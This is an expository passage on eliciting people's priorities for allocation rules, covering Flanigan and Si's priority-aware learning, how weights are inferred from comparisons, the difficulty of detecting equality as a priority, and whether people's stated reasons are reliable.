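Someone who is told that a will get the second good and asked who should get the first is choosing between two complete rules, aa and ba. Researchers could also ask people to choose between rules that differ in many cases. A person who compares "both goods to your sister" with "one good each" can apply all their priorities, separable or not. Questions about complete cars serve a similar purpose in multi-attribute theory.

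The difficulty is the number of rules, which is about 268 million in the kidney survey. If a person could rank them in any order, finding the one they rank highest would take at least 268,435,455 comparisons, because every other rule has to lose at least once. At the survey's average of 15 seconds per question, that would take about 128 years without a break.

Assumptions about a person's priorities reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the learner knows that only equality and family matter, a single comparison of aa with ab shows whether the weight on equality is above one third. Each comparison is still difficult, though, because a table of 28 decisions is hard to take in, and a language model's replies to every possible prompt are impossible to show. Whitfill and Slocum's workers were able to compare models that differed on only three prompts.

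Whole-rule questions are therefore most practical near the end, when a learner has narrowed the choice to a few candidates. Researchers could then describe what each rule would do over a year, such as how many people it would help and how much the worst-off would get. Here too, people can apply only the priorities that the description gives them information about. If it gives only the number of people helped, two rules that help the same number will look the same, even if they distribute the help very differently.

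### Asking for the priorities themselves

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly what they want from a rule. In their method, *priority-aware learning*, a person describes in words how the rule should and should not behave. The researcher or a program turns each statement into a formula that scores every rule. The person then answers comparisons and explains each choice, which may reveal more priorities. The learner reinterprets the earlier answers using the expanded list of priorities.

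The comparisons now only have to supply the weights. For each question, the learner works out how strongly each priority favours one option, by applying the formula to the possible background rules and combining the gaps. (If there are too many rules, it can use a sample.) Call the result cⱼ for priority j. It is positive if the priority favours y and negative if it favours y′. Valence and decisiveness are then

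valence = ω₁|c₁| + ω₂|c₂| + … + ωₘ|cₘ|

decisiveness = ω₁c₁ + ω₂c₂ + … + ωₘcₘ

The c's are all known numbers, so if the person makes no mistakes, the thresholds for indifference and conflict turn each answer into linear constraints on the weights.

Suppose someone says that they want to help their sister, a, but also to keep a promise to give b the first good. Helping the sister favours a by 0.5, and keeping the promise favours b by 1. If family has weight f and the promise has weight 1 − f, decisiveness in favour of a is 0.5f − (1 − f) = 1.5f − 1. If we don't allow for indecision, choosing a means that f is at least two thirds. With both thresholds at 0.25, choosing a means that f is at least 0.77, choosing b means that f is at most 0.55, and "I'm torn" means that f is between 0.55 and 0.77.

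A learner that knows the formulas can also avoid misreading inseparable priorities. In the earlier example, where the priorities were a 60% target for a and a promise to give a the first good, the learner could choose ab without asking any questions, because ab serves both priorities at least as well as any other rule.

### Why the list is not enough for equality

Even with a complete list, ordinary local comparisons can't reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority. If we add equality to the example with the sister and the promise, and the person averages over background rules, then c is 0 for equality at every question. Choosing a for the first good still means that 0.5 times the weight on family is at least the weight on the promise, but it doesn't constrain the weight on equality.

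The possible weights form a triangle, with all the weight on equality at one corner. Every local question cuts the triangle along a line through that corner, because a person who cared only about equality would have no reason to favour either option. However many cuts the learner makes, the remaining region stretches from that corner to the opposite side, where equality has no weight. The learner can therefore find out exactly how family compares with the promise but learn nothing about how either compares with equality.

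Reports of indifference can partly solve the problem in this model, though Flanigan and Si exclude them from their proof. Suppose family and equality are the only priorities, the person averages over backgrounds, and the learner somehow knows that their threshold for indifference is 0.25. Valence is then half the weight on family, so "I don't mind" means that this weight is below 0.5 and equality has the rest. That is enough to choose one good each. But if the learner has to estimate the threshold from the same answers, it can't distinguish a low weight on family from a high threshold.

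Stating the background is a more reliable fix. If the person knows that a gets the second good, equality favours b by 1 instead of cancelling out, so the cut no longer passes through the equality corner. The two methods work well together because someone who mentions equality has told the researcher which part of the background to describe, and follow-up questions can then measure how much equality matters to them.

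### Whether to trust what people say

Flanigan and Si have not tested their proposal on people, and say the best way to elicit priorities needs empirical study. They describe a related system, published by Enrico Liscio and colleagues in 2025, that estimates the relative importance of people's values. It represents each value by a short tag, such as "Cost-Effectiveness", and applies the values to a small set of policy options. Because people can judge the actual options, the system doesn't have to do the harder task of turning a statement about fairness into a ranking of millions of rules.

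That translation is the weakest step. Suppose four goods are worth 3, 1, 1 and 1 to whoever gets them, and a person says that two recipients should "share fairly". If this means an equal number of goods, each recipient gets two, and their benefits are 4 and 2. If it means equal benefit, one recipient gets the most valuable good and the other gets the remaining three, so each benefits by 3. Nothing in the original sentence favours either reading.

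Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner keep several possible formulas and ask for more information when they would lead to different decisions. Here, it would be enough to ask whether each person should get two goods or one should get the valuable good and the other the rest. They argue that people probably don't have exact values for every rule in their minds, and that an approximate list of real priorities may still be more faithful than a score model that can't represent them. If the weights are right and no formula is wrong by more than η for any rule, the total value of each rule is wrong by at most η, so regret is at most 2η.

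A forgotten priority can cause more regret. If the learner leaves out a priority with weight m and gets everything else right, regret can be as high as m (with each priority's values running from 0 to 1). Missing several minor concerns is therefore tolerable, but missing equality at a weight of 0.9 could cause regret of up to 0.9. Flanigan and Si think it is reasonable to assume that people will mention their most important priorities first. That assumption seems least certain for priorities about the whole rule. Someone who has just chosen between two patients and is asked why will probably talk about those two patients. They are more likely to mention equality in response to the opening question, which asks how the rule should behave overall.

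People may also invent their reasons. Flanigan and Si cite a 2001 paper by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and look for justifications afterwards. If he is right, a participant who cites a patient's children as the reason for a choice may have been responding to the patient's age, in which case the formulas would describe how people like to justify themselves.

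Researchers can check this by testing predictions. Formulas based on a person's own explanations should predict their next answers better than formulas based on somebody else's. If a person says children matter, removing the children from the description should change some of their choices. If they say equality comes first, they should switch to b on learning that the sister already gets the other good. A person who fails such a test may still hold the stated priority, because they may want the system to follow a principle they don't apply consistently themselves. A researcher would have to show them the conflict and ask whether they stand by the principle or their choices.

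Asking people to explain their answers can change their views as well as record them, as may have happened in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews. Such changes contaminate the data for anyone trying to predict what people would have said on their own, but they may be an improvement for someone designing a rule that people should be able to defend, provided the interviewer didn't steer the answers.

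Most people would probably lose patience with explaining every choice well before they finished the few tens of comparisons that Flanigan and Si consider realistic. A quicker procedure would ask people to list their priorities at the start and to explain an answer only when it contradicts the current list. The list also reduces the number of comparisons a learner needs, since the learner has to estimate one weight per priority instead of a score for every kind of patient.

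Language models could do some of the interviewing, and Flanigan and Si see a use for them in public deliberation. They want the model only to help people state their priorities, with the formulas and weights kept outside it where people can read them. A participant could then see that the system has given equality a weight of 0.1 and say that this is wrong.
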